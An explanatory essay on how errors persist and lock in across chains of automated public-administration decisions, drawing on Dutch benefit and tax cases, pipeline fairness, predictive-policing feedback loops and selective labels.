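# Lock-in in chains of automated institutional decisions

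## What decision chains and lock-in are

A decision chain is a series of decisions, often by different public bodies, in which each decision after the first uses the result of an earlier one as an input. Dutch support for families includes a short chain. The Social Insurance Bank (SVB), a national agency, pays child benefit to parents of children under 18, whatever their income. The Benefits Office (Dienst Toeslagen), a separate agency, pays a means-tested supplement called the child budget. A parent must normally already receive child benefit to get the child budget, so when the SVB refuses child benefit, the application for the child budget fails too. Marlies van Eck uses this as a model case of a chain in *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (2019), the summary of her doctoral thesis in law.

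A good deal of money depends on the link. Dienst Toeslagen paid 1.08 million child budgets in 2025, worth about €4.62 billion, or roughly €4,300 each (*Jaarrapportage 2025*, its annual report). As an exception to the link, parents of a child aged 16 or 17 may qualify without child benefit if they contribute to the child's upkeep, according to the tax authority's leaflet *Kunt u kindgebonden budget krijgen?* (Belastingdienst, 2023).

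*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces the chain from the municipality, where parents register a birth. The population register passes the child's details to the SVB, whose computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of applications automatically. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the file carried a fraud flag or because the case had an international element and the database lacked the necessary data. Once the SVB has decided, it notifies the Benefits Office, whose computers start preparing the application for the supplement.

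The SVB's decision is upstream of the decision to award or refuse the child budget because it supplies an input to it. The child budget decision is downstream because it relies on that input. Propagation is the passing of a decision's result, right or wrong, into downstream decisions. It often helps people. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government explained that filling in applications from earlier data makes applying easier and prevents many mistakes. It gave as a drawback that incomplete data from an earlier application carry over into the application for the child budget.

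### Van Eck's definition and its five elements

Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, found no Dutch national act that defines automated administrative decisions, only policy documents that classify the systems in various ways. Van Eck therefore wrote her own definition of an automated administrative chain decision. It is a formal order under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, meaning a written decision by a public authority that has effect in public law. An autonomous system makes the order "without direct human interference" and depends on data that the chain has already processed. The order in turn influences an order by another agency.

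The final condition makes the decision part of a chain. A program that calculates a fee and sends the bill but passes nothing on has automated a decision without creating a chain. The definition is otherwise rather narrow because it covers only full automation. Roehl (2022), in *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, distinguishes six types of automated administrative decision-making, from minimal automation to autonomous decisions. Smuha, in *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, notes that authorities leave a growing number of the sub-decisions underlying formal acts to algorithmic systems. The broader term "decision chain" also covers these partly automated cases, including chains in which a person signs every decision but relies on a computed input.

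Van Eck divides the making of a chain decision into five elements. In the child benefit case they look like this:

1. **Collecting information.** The SVB takes the birth and the family's details from the population register, and the parents can correct them on the form.
2. **Applying decision rules.** Programmers have turned the child benefit statute into instructions that a computer can execute.
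3. **Deciding.** The program applies those instructions to one family and produces a grant or a refusal.
4. **Receiving feedback.** A parent who disagrees can complain, object to the SVB or go to court. At this point a civil servant almost always looks at the file.
5. **Propagating.** The result travels to the Benefits Office, which builds its own decision on it.

Most administrative law concerns the third and fourth elements, because a citizen can't challenge a decision until one has been made. Van Eck adds propagation, which an objection may not affect. An objection takes weeks, while a data message can reach the next agency almost at once. She also found that some consequences of a decision can survive even after a court has quashed it.

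Chains also branch, so one upstream decision can feed several downstream decisions at agencies that have little to do with one another. For example, when the Dutch tax administration settles a person's income for the year, the figure enters a national database as that person's official income. Other agencies are then legally required to use it, as van Eck describes in *No Taxation Without Automation*.

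### From front-line officials to system designers

For most of the twentieth century, a person made the decision at each link in the chain. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with citizens and have substantial latitude, or discretion, in handing out benefits or penalties. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) showed how this discretion moved away from such officials in large agencies that process thousands of similar cases.

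Bovens and Zouridis's main example is the Dutch student grant. Officials once judged each student individually, sometimes unfairly. They might award a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But to automate one step, an agency has to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less room for judgment each year. By the early 1980s they mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. After a new statute in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that was replacing it, applicants enter their own data, no official handles routine cases, and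 the agency's computers draw income data from the tax authority and personal data from municipalities.

This final stage matters for chains because the boundaries between agencies become fluid. A street-level office kept its own files and formed its own view of a case, whereas a system-level agency takes part of its view from outside the agency.

After the change, system designers, legal staff and IT specialists who never meet an applicant still exercise discretion. They choose which definitions to use, how to make a vague statutory term precise and which databases to connect. These choices can be legally wrong. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the designers of the student finance system translated the travel expense rules in a way the administrative court did not accept. A designer's misreading affects everyone who meets the condition in the code, not only the people on one front-line official's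 caseload.

There is a good case for the newer arrangement. A program cannot look out of the window to see who owns a car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which expert systems strongly improved the legal quality of decisions. The shift has also been incomplete. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues reported studies in which inspectors and other operational staff kept some freedom of interpretation, partly because they controlled what they entered into the system. Ministers and senior managers also retain formal authority over every new link. The claim holds best for tax, benefits and fines, where statutes have an if-then structure that translates easily into code, and much less well for teaching or nursing.

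### Rules, scores and language models

Public discussion tends to put all these systems under the heading of "algorithms" or "AI", which hides differences that matter for error.

A rule-based program, such as the SVB's child benefit program, applies instructions that people wrote in advance and always gives the same result for the same data. Algorithm Register's *Child benefit*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, gives 1990 as the program's starting date and the child benefit statute as the source of its rules. The programs that Zouridis and colleagues studied do little besides calculate. If a rule-based program contains a mistake, it repeats the mistake in every matching case. Someone reading the code can in principle find the mistake, but Zouridis and colleagues found that the rules in old systems were almost untraceable in practice.

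A statistical score estimates how likely some outcome, such as fraud, is in a new case, based on characteristics that went together with that outcome in past cases. Even a score that works as intended will be wrong for some people. The danger in a chain of decisions is that this uncertainty gets lost, and a later institution treats a resemblance to earlier fraud cases as proof of fraud.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. An official might use one to summarise a file or draft a decision. Fluent output can still omit or invent facts, and repeating a request may produce different wording. Bovens and Zouridis wrote long before such models existed, and Zouridis and colleagues explicitly excluded artificial intelligence, so the findings on Dutch chains may not apply to them.

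One chain can contain more than one kind of system. Computers decided about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns submitted each year, and pre-set fraud risk rules selected the rest for an official to handle. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the tax administration had announced that data analysis would replace those risk rules. A statistical method would then select the returns that go to an official, while a rule-based program would still calculate the tax for everyone else.

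### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path dependent when where it ends up depends on its early steps. A simple model from probability theory is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that, at the outset, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Early draws change the share most. The first draw moves it from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, while a single draw from an urn of 100 balls moves it by less than one percentage point.

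No share of red in the urn is the correct one, so no outcome is a mistake. Lock-in is a stronger form of path dependence, in which a choice persists because changing it has become very difficult or unlikely, even when people know it is wrong. Economists often connect it with increasing returns, where each use of an option makes the next use more attractive. Lock-in is better understood as a matter of degree, because people can disagree about when a change counts as very difficult. It can affect the refusal that one family received or the rule in the program that produced thousands of refusals. An agency may fix the rule for future cases and leave the old refusals in place.

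Persistence by itself is weak evidence of lock-in, and three situations are easy to confuse.

A decision can be old without being locked in. When the child budget was still a bill, members of the Tweede Kamer asked why one organisation could not run both schemes. The government replied that the new payment depended on income and therefore belonged under the general act for income-dependent schemes. The schemes have stayed separate since then, but Dienst Toeslagen now expects them to merge under a new governing coalition's plans.

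Other decisions are stable because they are correct. If a family does not meet the conditions for child benefit, every competent review will confirm the refusal, so even a hundred confirmations would not be evidence of lock-in.

A decision is locked in only if it persists after someone has shown it to be wrong. For example, a parent might prove that the SVB made an error, and the SVB might withdraw its refusal, but the Benefits Office might leave its own refusal in place because its systems cannot easily process a change to a past year. Establishing lock-in therefore requires evidence that the decision was wrong, that the responsible body knew or could have known this, and that the decision or its effects continued anyway. Lock-in is easier to establish when "wrong" means contrary to law or to the facts of a case. When it means bad policy, the supposed error may be a political disagreement.

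Corrections also propagate through the chain, and they can cause harm too. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2025), the explanatory memorandum to a Dutch bill on allowances, addresses cases in which another authority changes a decision retroactively and the citizen must then repay an allowance. The government proposed to prevent repayment where the person could not reasonably have known that they were not entitled to the allowance. This should not count as lock-in, because the earlier award would stand on purpose, to protect someone who relied on it.

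### Stacking, and what holds a decision in place

Stacking means building further decisions on an earlier one, so that correcting the first requires revisiting the rest. It is not a settled technical term. Van Eck uses "chain decisions", and other related terms are "compound decisions" and "pipelines", a computing word for a sequence of programs in which each feeds the next. These terms differ slightly in meaning. In a well-built computing pipeline, an engineer can correct an input and rerun everything overnight, but a public authority's downstream decision is a legal act with its own deadline for objections, and it may involve money that the recipient has already spent. Reversal, which means undoing a decision along with the downstream decisions and effects that rested on it, therefore requires much more than correcting a database entry.

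A wrong decision can stay in place through several mechanisms: its errors pass into later decisions, it shapes data that then seem to confirm it, later reviewers defer to it, it becomes legally final, the burden of correcting it falls on the citizen, and the agency has something to lose by reversing it. The literature on these mechanisms uses several terms with fairly exact meanings.

| Term | Meaning |
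|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A process in which a decision affects the data that people use to make or judge later decisions |
| Selective labels | Outcome data that exist only for the cases an earlier decision allowed anyone to observe |
| Automation bias | The tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it |
| Finality | The legal rule that a decision stands once the time or the routes for challenging it have run out |
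| Burden of correction | The time, money and effort a person must spend to have an official error put right |
| Institutional ratchet | A pattern in which routine pressure moves a system one way and only exceptional outside force moves it back |
| Provenance record | A log of which data, rules and earlier decisions produced a given decision |

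## How an early error passes into later decisions

The harm an early error does as it passes down the chain depends partly on how often later links detect it, and simple arithmetic shows how often they would need to.

### The arithmetic of inherited errors

If the first decision in a chain of five is wrong in 2% of cases, and each later decision corrects 10% of the errors it inherits, then an error has a 90% chance of getting past each later decision. The share of cases still wrong at the end is 0.02 × 0.9⁴, or 1.31%. Out of a million cases, the first decision would get 20,000 wrong, and about 13,100 would still be wrong after the fifth.

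Later links also make their own mistakes. If each of five links errs independently in 2% of cases and nobody catches anything, 90.4% of cases (0.98⁵) have no errors and 9.6% have at least one. A manager who audits only one link will find 98% accuracy and have little reason to suspect the higher overall error rate. If each link also catches 10% of the errors it inherits, the share of cases with an error falls only to 7.9%.

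Real errors are probably not independent, because they tend to cluster on people with complicated lives. If the same 2% of people suffered an error at every link, only 2% of files would contain an error, but each of those files would contain five. So 9.6% is close to the largest share of people who could suffer an error, but clustering would leave those affected worse off than they would be if errors were independent.

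The 10% catch rate also assumes that each link can detect mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a benefits office verifies an applicant's income by looking it up in the database that the tax office filled. This check can catch an error made in copying the figure from the database, but not a figure that was already wrong there, because it compares the figure with itself. Four such checks leave the whole 2% in place, and adding more would not reduce it. The same problem arises when one language model checks another's summary without access to the original file.

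A plausibility test can do slightly better, for example by flagging an implausibly high income. But if all four links apply the same test, an error that passes it once will pass it every time. The four links would then catch only 10% of the errors and leave 1.8% of cases wrong, whereas four independent tests that each caught 10% would together catch 34%. If a single check against outside evidence, such as a call to the employer, caught half of the errors, it would leave 1% of cases wrong and catch more errors than the four independent tests combined.

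An early error spreads to more decisions when the chain branches. If each decision feeds three others, one wrong decision leads to three more at the second level, nine at the third and 27 at the fourth, for a total of 40. A correction has to travel along the same branches. Suppose that the first agency corrects its decision, that each message to the next agency works nine times out of ten, and that no agency can act until it hears from the one before it. On average, about 31 of the 40 decisions are corrected and nine stay wrong.

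### Van Eck's two case studies

Van Eck's doctoral research gives some idea of how much checking real chains contain, although it did not measure error rates. She did qualitative field research on how the SVB awards child benefit and how the Dutch tax administration handles wage and income tax, including how it determines each person's official income. The two processes look similar as flows of information but differ in law, since the state grants money in one and takes it in the other. She compared each step with four principles of good administration: fair play, carefulness, the right of defence and equal treatment.

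The SVB's 77% rate of full automation covers only applications and so understates the role of the SVB's rule-based programs. Once the SVB has granted child benefit, computers make almost all the later decisions until the child turns 18.

In the tax case, where the rate is 90%, the software marks some returns as too hard for the computer, but staff review only some of these, chosen mostly by fraud risk. A return that the designers meant a person to review may therefore go through without human review. Selection by fraud risk is also poorly suited to finding mistakes that cost the taxpayer money, because those do not look like fraud.

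Van Eck also wanted to examine the programmed decision rules, but the SVB did not provide its own. She could study part of the tax administration's rules, but they were unsuitable for the audit she planned. She concluded that a citizen cannot fully contest such a decision and that a judge cannot fully determine whether it is lawful. If someone questions a decision, the agency will probably reconstruct the reasoning for that case alone. This may show that one family was wrongly refused without exposing the faulty instruction that caused the error.

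Van Eck's most important finding for lock-in is that when a court quashes a decision, other agencies that relied on it may hold back from reviewing past decisions because they fear unforeseen consequences in their IT systems. In Dutch law, a quashed decision counts as never having existed. The SVB can easily carry out the ruling and pay the child benefit after all. The next agency has a harder job, because it based its own decision on the quashed one and its computers have long since processed the result.

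An agency that makes a chain decision does not regard the consequences at other agencies as its responsibility, and in *No Taxation Without Automation* van Eck describes how authorities "ping pong" the taxpayer between them. The two case studies show that a citizen can win in court and still not get everything back, even when every agency follows its own procedures. Both come from one country, so they can't show how often any of this happens.

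### How an income figure becomes binding

The tax case also shows how a chain can lose the ability to catch an error. Employers and benefits agencies withhold tax from wages and benefits and report the amounts to the tax administration. They usually do this with payroll software that private companies build to specifications the administration issues each year. After the tax year ends, the administration determines each person's official income (*authentiek inkomensgegeven*), which other authorities must use wherever a statute requires it.

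People who do not have to file a tax return take no part in determining their income figure and receive no formal decision about it, so at first they have nothing to challenge. According to van Eck, their legal protection begins only when another agency uses the figure in its own decision. People who do file a return receive a tax assessment, which they can contest, normally within six weeks.

Child benefit decisions start from data in the population register, but a member of staff investigates by hand when a parent corrects that data on the application form. By contrast, officials who rely on the income database must use its figure, even when they have good reason to doubt it. In the earlier arithmetic, this duty sets the catch rate of every downstream link close to zero.

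There are sound reasons to require agencies to use the same income figure. Citizens don't have to send the same payslips to several offices, and nobody can declare a low income to one agency and a high one to another. A correct binding figure also protects people from an official who would rather use a different one. The arrangement works well as long as the source is accurate and the figure means the same thing at each agency.

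The meaning of data often changes when another organisation reuses it, though. *We are not our data* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, points out that "income" may mean only a monthly salary to one organisation and include benefits and allowances for another. A payment that makes no difference in one setting can therefore cause a wrongful refusal in another. Van Eck raised the related problem that tax law sometimes adopts a convenient fiction about the facts, which may be a good choice for tax purposes but can have disproportionate effects when another agency reuses it. In such a chain, a citizen can get the wrong decision even though nobody has made a mistake in the ordinary sense and each organisation could pass an audit.

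### The digital cage

Peeters and Widlak (2018), in *The digital cage*, studied the Dutch civil registry's master data management system, in which many agencies draw on one authoritative copy of each record. Their title adapts the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage", his image for a society run by rules and procedures that individuals cannot control. Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022), in *Dismantling Digital Cages*, explain that information systems and algorithms partly take over the role of those rules. Officials lose discretion, and agencies treat the data as reality even when the data are wrong.

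Nouws and colleagues retell one of Peeters and Widlak's cases. Someone registered a woman's car incorrectly, and nobody told her. The wrong registration eventually led to large tax debts, which she did not owe, at several public organisations. She could not find out who had made the mistake or which organisation had the power to correct it.

The case shows how agencies come to treat a wrong record as fact. An agency that receives the registration has no reason to check where the car is or who drives it, so it can apply its own rules correctly and still bill the wrong person. When she complains, an employee who looks up the record finds that it matches the bill, because the bill was based on the record. Several agencies can reach the same conclusion by relying on this single entry, and an outsider may mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

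In the Netherlands, a change to someone's personal records reaches all affiliated agencies within 24 hours, according to Radboud Recharge's *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government*, an interview with van Eck. The network grew over almost fifty years as the government created a registry for each new situation and connected it to the existing ones, some of which are now up to 40 years old. Van Eck gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a detail wrongly recorded in one place could disrupt a family's life for years.

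A correction may spread through the databases as fast as the error did, but the tax bills and refusals that agencies have already sent out remain in effect until someone at each agency reopens them.

In *The Digital Cage*, a talk about a book he wrote with Peeters, Widlak gives the example of Esther, a model citizen who travels abroad too often for work and loses almost everything as a result, from her parking permit to her right to vote. It is harder to say how common such cases are. *65 thousand persons labelled as missing on an annual basis*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports that the population register listed nearly 550,000 people as having left for an unknown destination between 1999 and 2008. Half reappeared within two years, and a large proportion registered elsewhere in the Netherlands within six months.

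These figures suggest that the label often applied to people who had never left the country. They also establish that uncertain entries about people's whereabouts were routine, so the way other agencies treated those entries mattered a great deal. They do not show that using the label was a mistake, because an official may not have known where a person was. Nor do they show how many people lost a benefit or a permit in the meantime.

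According to *The Dutch Digital Infrastructure Part 2* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an advisory body, had warned in 2011 that the government assumed its data was reliable, ignored margins of error and shifted the resulting problems onto citizens.

The cage may also result partly from how agencies organize design work. Nouws and colleagues observed ten meetings of a group of Dutch public bodies that was drawing up policies for the control of algorithms, and interviewed four of its project leaders. The design work they describe concentrated on the technology and tended to run in a straight line from plan to finished system, so later experience had little chance to change the design. Four interviews are weak support for a general claim, but if the account is right, an agency could loosen the cage by changing who takes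 part in the design and what happens after launch.

### When automation lowers error

The share of cases that end up wrong also depends on how often the first decision is wrong. US unemployment insurance has unusually good data on this because every state must re-investigate a random sample of its claims each week, including denied claims. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2023) analysed these audits for all 50 states from 2002 to 2018. The state agency was wholly or partly responsible for an error in 7.34% of the audited claims. If the first link in the five-link chain had that error rate instead of 2%, 4.8% of cases would still be wrong after four independent checks that each caught 10% of the remaining errors.

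Young and colleagues asked how errors vary with a programme's complexity and with automation. They measured complexity by counting how many of five rules a state had, such as a waiting period before payments start or a higher benefit for claimants with dependants. Each rule requires the agency to collect another fact or make another calculation. They measured automation by the number of claims filed over the internet or by other electronic means. This measures how claims reach the agency, but an official may still decide them.

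In an average yearly sample of 874 audited claims, one additional rule was associated with about 3.7 more errors, and 100 additional electronic claims with about 1.9 more. In states with complex rules, the error rate was about 2.5 times as high where electronic filing was common as where it was rare, but in states with simple rules it was about the same in both cases. Where hardly anyone filed electronically, the complexity of the rules made no detectable difference to the error rate.

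The software may not have followed complicated statutes faithfully, states may have bought technology at the expense of experienced staff, or agencies may have done too little to adjust their systems when the rules changed. Young and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and a comparison of states over time cannot rule out that something else drove both electronic filing and errors. The filing measure is also somewhat doubtful. In the paper's text, electronic claims rise from 10% to 72% of the total, but a summary table gives an average of 85%, which is roughly the combined share of internet and telephone claims.

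The audits show that electronic filing did no detectable harm in simple programmes, but not that it helped. Evidence that automation lowers error comes from other work, some of which Young and colleagues cite. They report that states that adopted standardised data-processing systems from the federal government made fewer overpayments.

Krause and Hong (2025), in *Organizational adaptation, task complexity, and effective administration of unemployment programs*, examined IT modernisation reforms in the same state agencies between 2002 and 2022. The reforms lowered overall error rates by about 21% over 60 months. They also closed the gap between simple caseloads and complex ones, meaning those in which many claimants were looking for work in a different occupation.

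This appears to contradict Young and colleagues, who found the worst results where electronic filing was combined with complex rules. The findings may be compatible, since an agency can add a web form to an old system without rebuilding it, and a claimant's circumstances can be complicated in ways that differ from the complexity of a statute. On this reading, automation lowers error when the rules are few and definite, or when the agency reorganises its work around the new system. This is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. Krause and Hong add that the reforms favoured efficiency over access to benefits, so a lower error rate may reflect money saved more than fewer wrongful refusals.

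The results give some reason for caution about adding links to a decision chain. A benefit with simple rules becomes more complex once it depends on a second agency's definition of income and a third agency's record of who lives where. Each link may spare the applicant a form, but it also adds a condition that programmers have to translate into code correctly and keep up to date.

### Why fair stages can add up to an unfair chain

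An overall error rate does not show who bears the errors. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, asked what happens to fairness when one decision filters people for the next. They worked with a standard called equal opportunity, under which people who truly qualify have the same chance of a favourable decision whatever group they belong to. If Y = 1 means that a person qualifies, Ŷ = 1 that the decision is favourable, and A is the person's group, the standard is

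P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Suppose a process has two stages, and people must pass the first to succeed at the second. Suppose also that, among people who qualify for the final award, members of two groups have the same chance of passing each stage. A qualified person's overall chance is the chance of passing the first stage multiplied by the chance of then passing the second. Both chances are the same for the two groups, so the product is too, and the whole chain is fair.

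Unequal treatment also compounds from stage to stage. If one group's qualified members pass each of five stages at 95% of the other group's rate, they pass all five at about 77% (0.95⁵) of the other group's rate. A gap that looks tolerable at each office may be hard to defend across the whole chain.

The guarantee fails when the first stage applies its own standard. Bower and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who would be good at the work but has a poor CV because nobody taught her to write one. An interview panel may be perfectly fair to everyone with a good CV and still exclude her.

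In a made-up benefit scheme, 100 settled residents and 100 recent movers are eligible, but the movers more often lack a required document. A registration office forwards every application with complete documents and rejects the others. An assessment office then approves 90% of the eligible people who reach it from each group.

| | Settled residents | Recent movers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 100 | 100 |
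| Eligible people with complete documents, whom the registration office forwards | 90 | 60 |
| Eligible people whom the assessment office approves | 81 | 54 |

Each office meets the equal opportunity standard by its own measure. Everyone with complete documents gets through registration, and every eligible person who reaches the assessment office has a 90% chance of approval there. Yet an eligible settled resident has an 81% chance of receiving the benefit, and an eligible mover has only a 54% chance. The calculation is the same whether the offices use rule-based programs, statistical scores or human judgment.

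The assessment office cannot repair this by being more generous. Even if it approved all 60 eligible movers who reach it, that would still be fewer than the 81 settled residents it approves. It could equalise the outcome at 54 by approving only 60% of the eligible settled residents it sees, but that would mean refusing people who are entitled to the money. The problem has to be fixed at registration, where the office could help applicants find the missing document or accept another proof. The assessment office is unlikely to ask for this change, because the 40 eligible movers whom registration turned away do not appear in its files.

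## How decisions create the data that seem to confirm them

The eligible movers whom the registration office turned away are missing from the assessment office's statistics. If managers use those statistics to estimate how many movers qualify, they will find few and may see no reason to change the document rule. Such feedback loops make errors hard to find because a decision partly determines the evidence that might show it was wrong.

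### The first draws from a Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, the earlier model of path dependence, is also a feedback loop in its simplest form. Each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn, which makes that colour more likely next time.

Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball and the first draw is red. It now holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw has a 2/3 chance of being red. The probability of drawing two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the same is true of two blues. The remaining 1/3 is the probability of drawing one of each colour, in either order. After two draws, the urn is therefore equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. The pattern continues with further draws. After 98 draws, the urn holds 100 balls and is equally likely to contain any number of red balls from 1 to 99.

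The share of red can settle anywhere because nothing pulls it back towards one half. If 70% of the balls are red, the next draw has a 70% chance of being red, so on average the share stays at 70%. If the first draw is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half the urn. If the first two draws are both red, the chance is 87.5%.

### Predictive policing as an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) applied this urn to software that uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Their model has one officer and two districts. Each ball is a recorded incident, coloured by district. Every day the officer visits one district, chosen with probability equal to its share of the balls. If she discovers a crime there, she records it, which adds a ball of that district's colour. The aim is to send police to each district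 in proportion to its crime. They generously assume that an officer who visits a district discovers crime at the true rate.

If both districts have the same crime rate, this is a Pólya urn that fills more slowly, because on many days no ball is added. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share then follows a beta distribution, a probability distribution for shares. The distribution depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start, not on the crime rate. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. A longer starting history reduces the role of chance but preserves any imbalance in the records. An urn that began with 609 records from one district and 379 from the other would almost certainly settle within five percentage points of a 62–38 split, even though the districts had equal crime rates. An officer who instead chose her district by tossing a coin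 would eventually find that the rates were the same.

Now suppose that district A has a crime rate of 10% and district B a rate of 11%. If n is a district's number of balls and λ its crime rate, the chance that the next ball added belongs to A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

If neighborhoods A and B start with equal records, the next recorded crime has a 47.6% chance of coming from A and a 52.4% chance of coming from B, which matches their true shares of crime. But B gains slightly on average, and each gain brings it more visits, which produce more records. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of visits approaches 100% with probability 1.

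The proof describes the limit, which the urn can take an extremely long time to approach. If the urn follows its average path from equal counts, B's count has to grow about 31-billion-fold before B holds 90% of the records. No police force will ever collect that many records, so two such similar districts would mostly keep their historical split. Runaway concentration is a more realistic danger when crime rates differ a lot. If B had twice A's crime rate, an 81-fold increase in B's count would be enough. Concentration also happens faster when software discards old records, because each new incident then counts for more.

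Ensign and colleagues next ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. The data combine police records with estimates of drug use based on public health surveys.

| Region of Oakland | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Region with the most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Region with the second most | 379 | 2.82 |
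| Randomly chosen region | 7 | 2.36 |

The top region had 87 times as many records as the random one but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. If patrols were proportional to drug use, the top region would receive 57% of them when paired with the second region and 61% when paired with the random one. Ensign and colleagues simulated each pair 1,000 times over 1,000 days, with each record having a 1% chance of expiring each day. When only police discoveries counted, the urns converged on sending every patrol to the top region.

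They also tested a version of PredPol, a commercial statistical program that treats crime somewhat like earthquakes, so that each incident temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same area. They ran 300 simulations of one year each. The program's allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares.

### Incidents that arrive without a patrol

These results depend on incidents being discovered only where police go. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that the same mathematics works well for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere and record tremors wherever they happen.

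Calls from residents can inform the police of crime where no patrol is present. Ensign and colleagues extended their model to include such reports, assuming that people report crime at its true rate whether or not a patrol is nearby. With the Oakland figures and equal weight for reports and discoveries, their equation gives the top region about 60% of patrols when it is paired with the second region and 66% when it is paired with the random one. Ensign and colleagues stress that both shares are still too high, but the error is only three to five percentage points, whereas without reports the model sends all patrols to the top region.

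The protection that reports offer therefore depends on the offence. A burglary victim has good reason to call the police, but drug use often has no victim to report it. Ensign and colleagues also acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is noisy and varies by area and type of crime.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction for incidents that police discover on patrol. If 90% of patrols go to one of two equally criminal districts, the police will find nine incidents there for every one in the other. The correction discards each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. On average, it keeps a tenth of the nine incidents and nine-tenths of the one, so the two districts' counts become equal. A police force can apply this filter to the data it feeds into a commercial program without seeing the program's code. In the simulations, the corrected urn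 models converged on the true ratio, and PredPol's allocations fluctuated around it. They caution that the correction may fail if discoveries and reports do not reflect true crime rates.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that racial bias grew in most scenarios under all three systems tested, but not when changes in reported and discovered crime moved police attention to other neighbourhoods. Gaps between neighbourhoods grew more steadily. None of these studies followed real patrols over time, so although they show that runaway loops can happen under plausible conditions, they don't show how often they do.

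Skewed police patrols also affect agencies later in the decision chain. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, describe US criminal justice as a pipeline that includes surveillance, pretrial detention, sentencing and parole. They trace runaway feedback to the surveillance decision. An audit of only the current policing algorithm may miss this feedback, because the algorithm can treat its data fairly and still rely on records that earlier patrols distorted.

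### Selective labels

Labels are the recorded outcomes that developers train a model to predict. They are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

The table describes a hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants. The two middle columns show what each group would do if released, which nobody in the court knows in advance.

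| Judge's decision | Would return for trial | Would fail to return | What the court observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 700 | 630 | 70 | 630 returns and 70 failures |
| Detain 300 | 240 | 60 | Neither number |

The court sees 70 failures and may conclude that the judge was too lenient, but it cannot see that the judge detained 240 people needlessly. If the numbers in the bottom row were reversed, so that 240 of the detained people would have fled, the court's data would be the same.

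Detained defendants attend their hearings because guards bring them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that this attendance results from detention and doesn't show what the defendants would have done if free. A developer who counts it as a success will make people whom judges considered dangerous look reliable, while a developer who excludes these cases will have no outcomes for them.

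*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the remaining cases estimates something narrower than what the court wants to know. In the bail example, the model estimates how often people fail to return among those whom judges chose to release. Suppose that judges release young defendants only when a parent comes to court to vouch for them, and that the file does not record this. Young people will then look reliable in the data, and the model will underestimate the risk for those without such support. Missing outcomes can therefore also make a model more lenient than the judges it learned from, so they do not always confirm the earlier decision.

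A lender finds out that it accepted a bad borrower when the borrower stops paying, but it never finds out that it refused a good one. Suppose that 80% of people in every district would repay a loan, and that a lender tries five borrowers in each district and leaves if three or more default. It will wrongly leave about 6% of the districts by chance. Where it stays, further loans will correct a misleading start. Where it leaves, it makes no more loans that could reveal the mistake, so the mistake becomes permanent without anyone deciding to keep it.

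Public bodies face the same problem whenever they choose whom to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare assessments, financial audits and medical tests among the settings where researchers have found it. The Dutch tax administration plans to replace its fraud risk rules with data analysis, and it could face the problem too. If the old rules determined which returns officials examined, a statistical score trained on the results would have little information about fraud in the returns that the rules let through, and could continue to miss it.

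Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* notes that every method for doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses new statistical methods for evaluation with selectively labelled data, which another research team developed and demonstrated in a real criminal justice setting.

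### Predictions that change what they predict

Even when everyone can observe an outcome, a decision may have helped cause it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

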